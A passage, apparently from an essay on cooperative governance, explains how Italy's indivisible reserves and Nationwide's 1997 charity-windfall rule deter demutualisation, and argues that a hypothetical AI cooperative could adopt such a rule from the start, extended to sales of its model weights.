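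Indivisible reserves remove the windfall members could gain by closing or converting a cooperative, rather than limiting investors. In Italy, cooperatives must put at least 30% of each year's profit into reserves that members can never share out, and they receive tax advantages in return. If a cooperative closes or gives up its status, what remains goes to funds that support other cooperatives. But nobody can sell a claim on those reserves, so the cooperative grows only about as fast as its profits allow. The protection also depends on the law, which can change. When Italy reorganised its small cooperative banks in 2016, it let the larger ones move their business into an ordinary company if they paid the state 20% of their capital. Banca di Cambiano in Tuscany did so.

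Nationwide made conversion harder by removing new members' financial incentive to vote for it. From November 1997, while carpetbaggers were trying to convert the society, anyone who opened an account had to agree that any windfall would go to charity. Members narrowly rejected a proposal to convert in 1998. Most of them had joined before the new rule and would still have been paid, so the rule can't fully explain that vote, but its effect grows as new members replace old ones. British building societies need approval from three-quarters of the savers who vote to convert. If a tenth of the members are replaced each year, 27% will have no windfall to gain after three years. If they all vote no, conversion fails even if everyone else votes yes.

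An AI cooperative could adopt this rule on its first day, when members would have nothing to give up. If it waited until its model was worth billions, it would have to ask members to vote away tens of thousands of dollars each. The rule would also need to cover sales of the model itself. Otherwise, a board could sell the weights and members' conversations to an investor-owned company, leaving members in control of a cooperative that no longer had a model to train.
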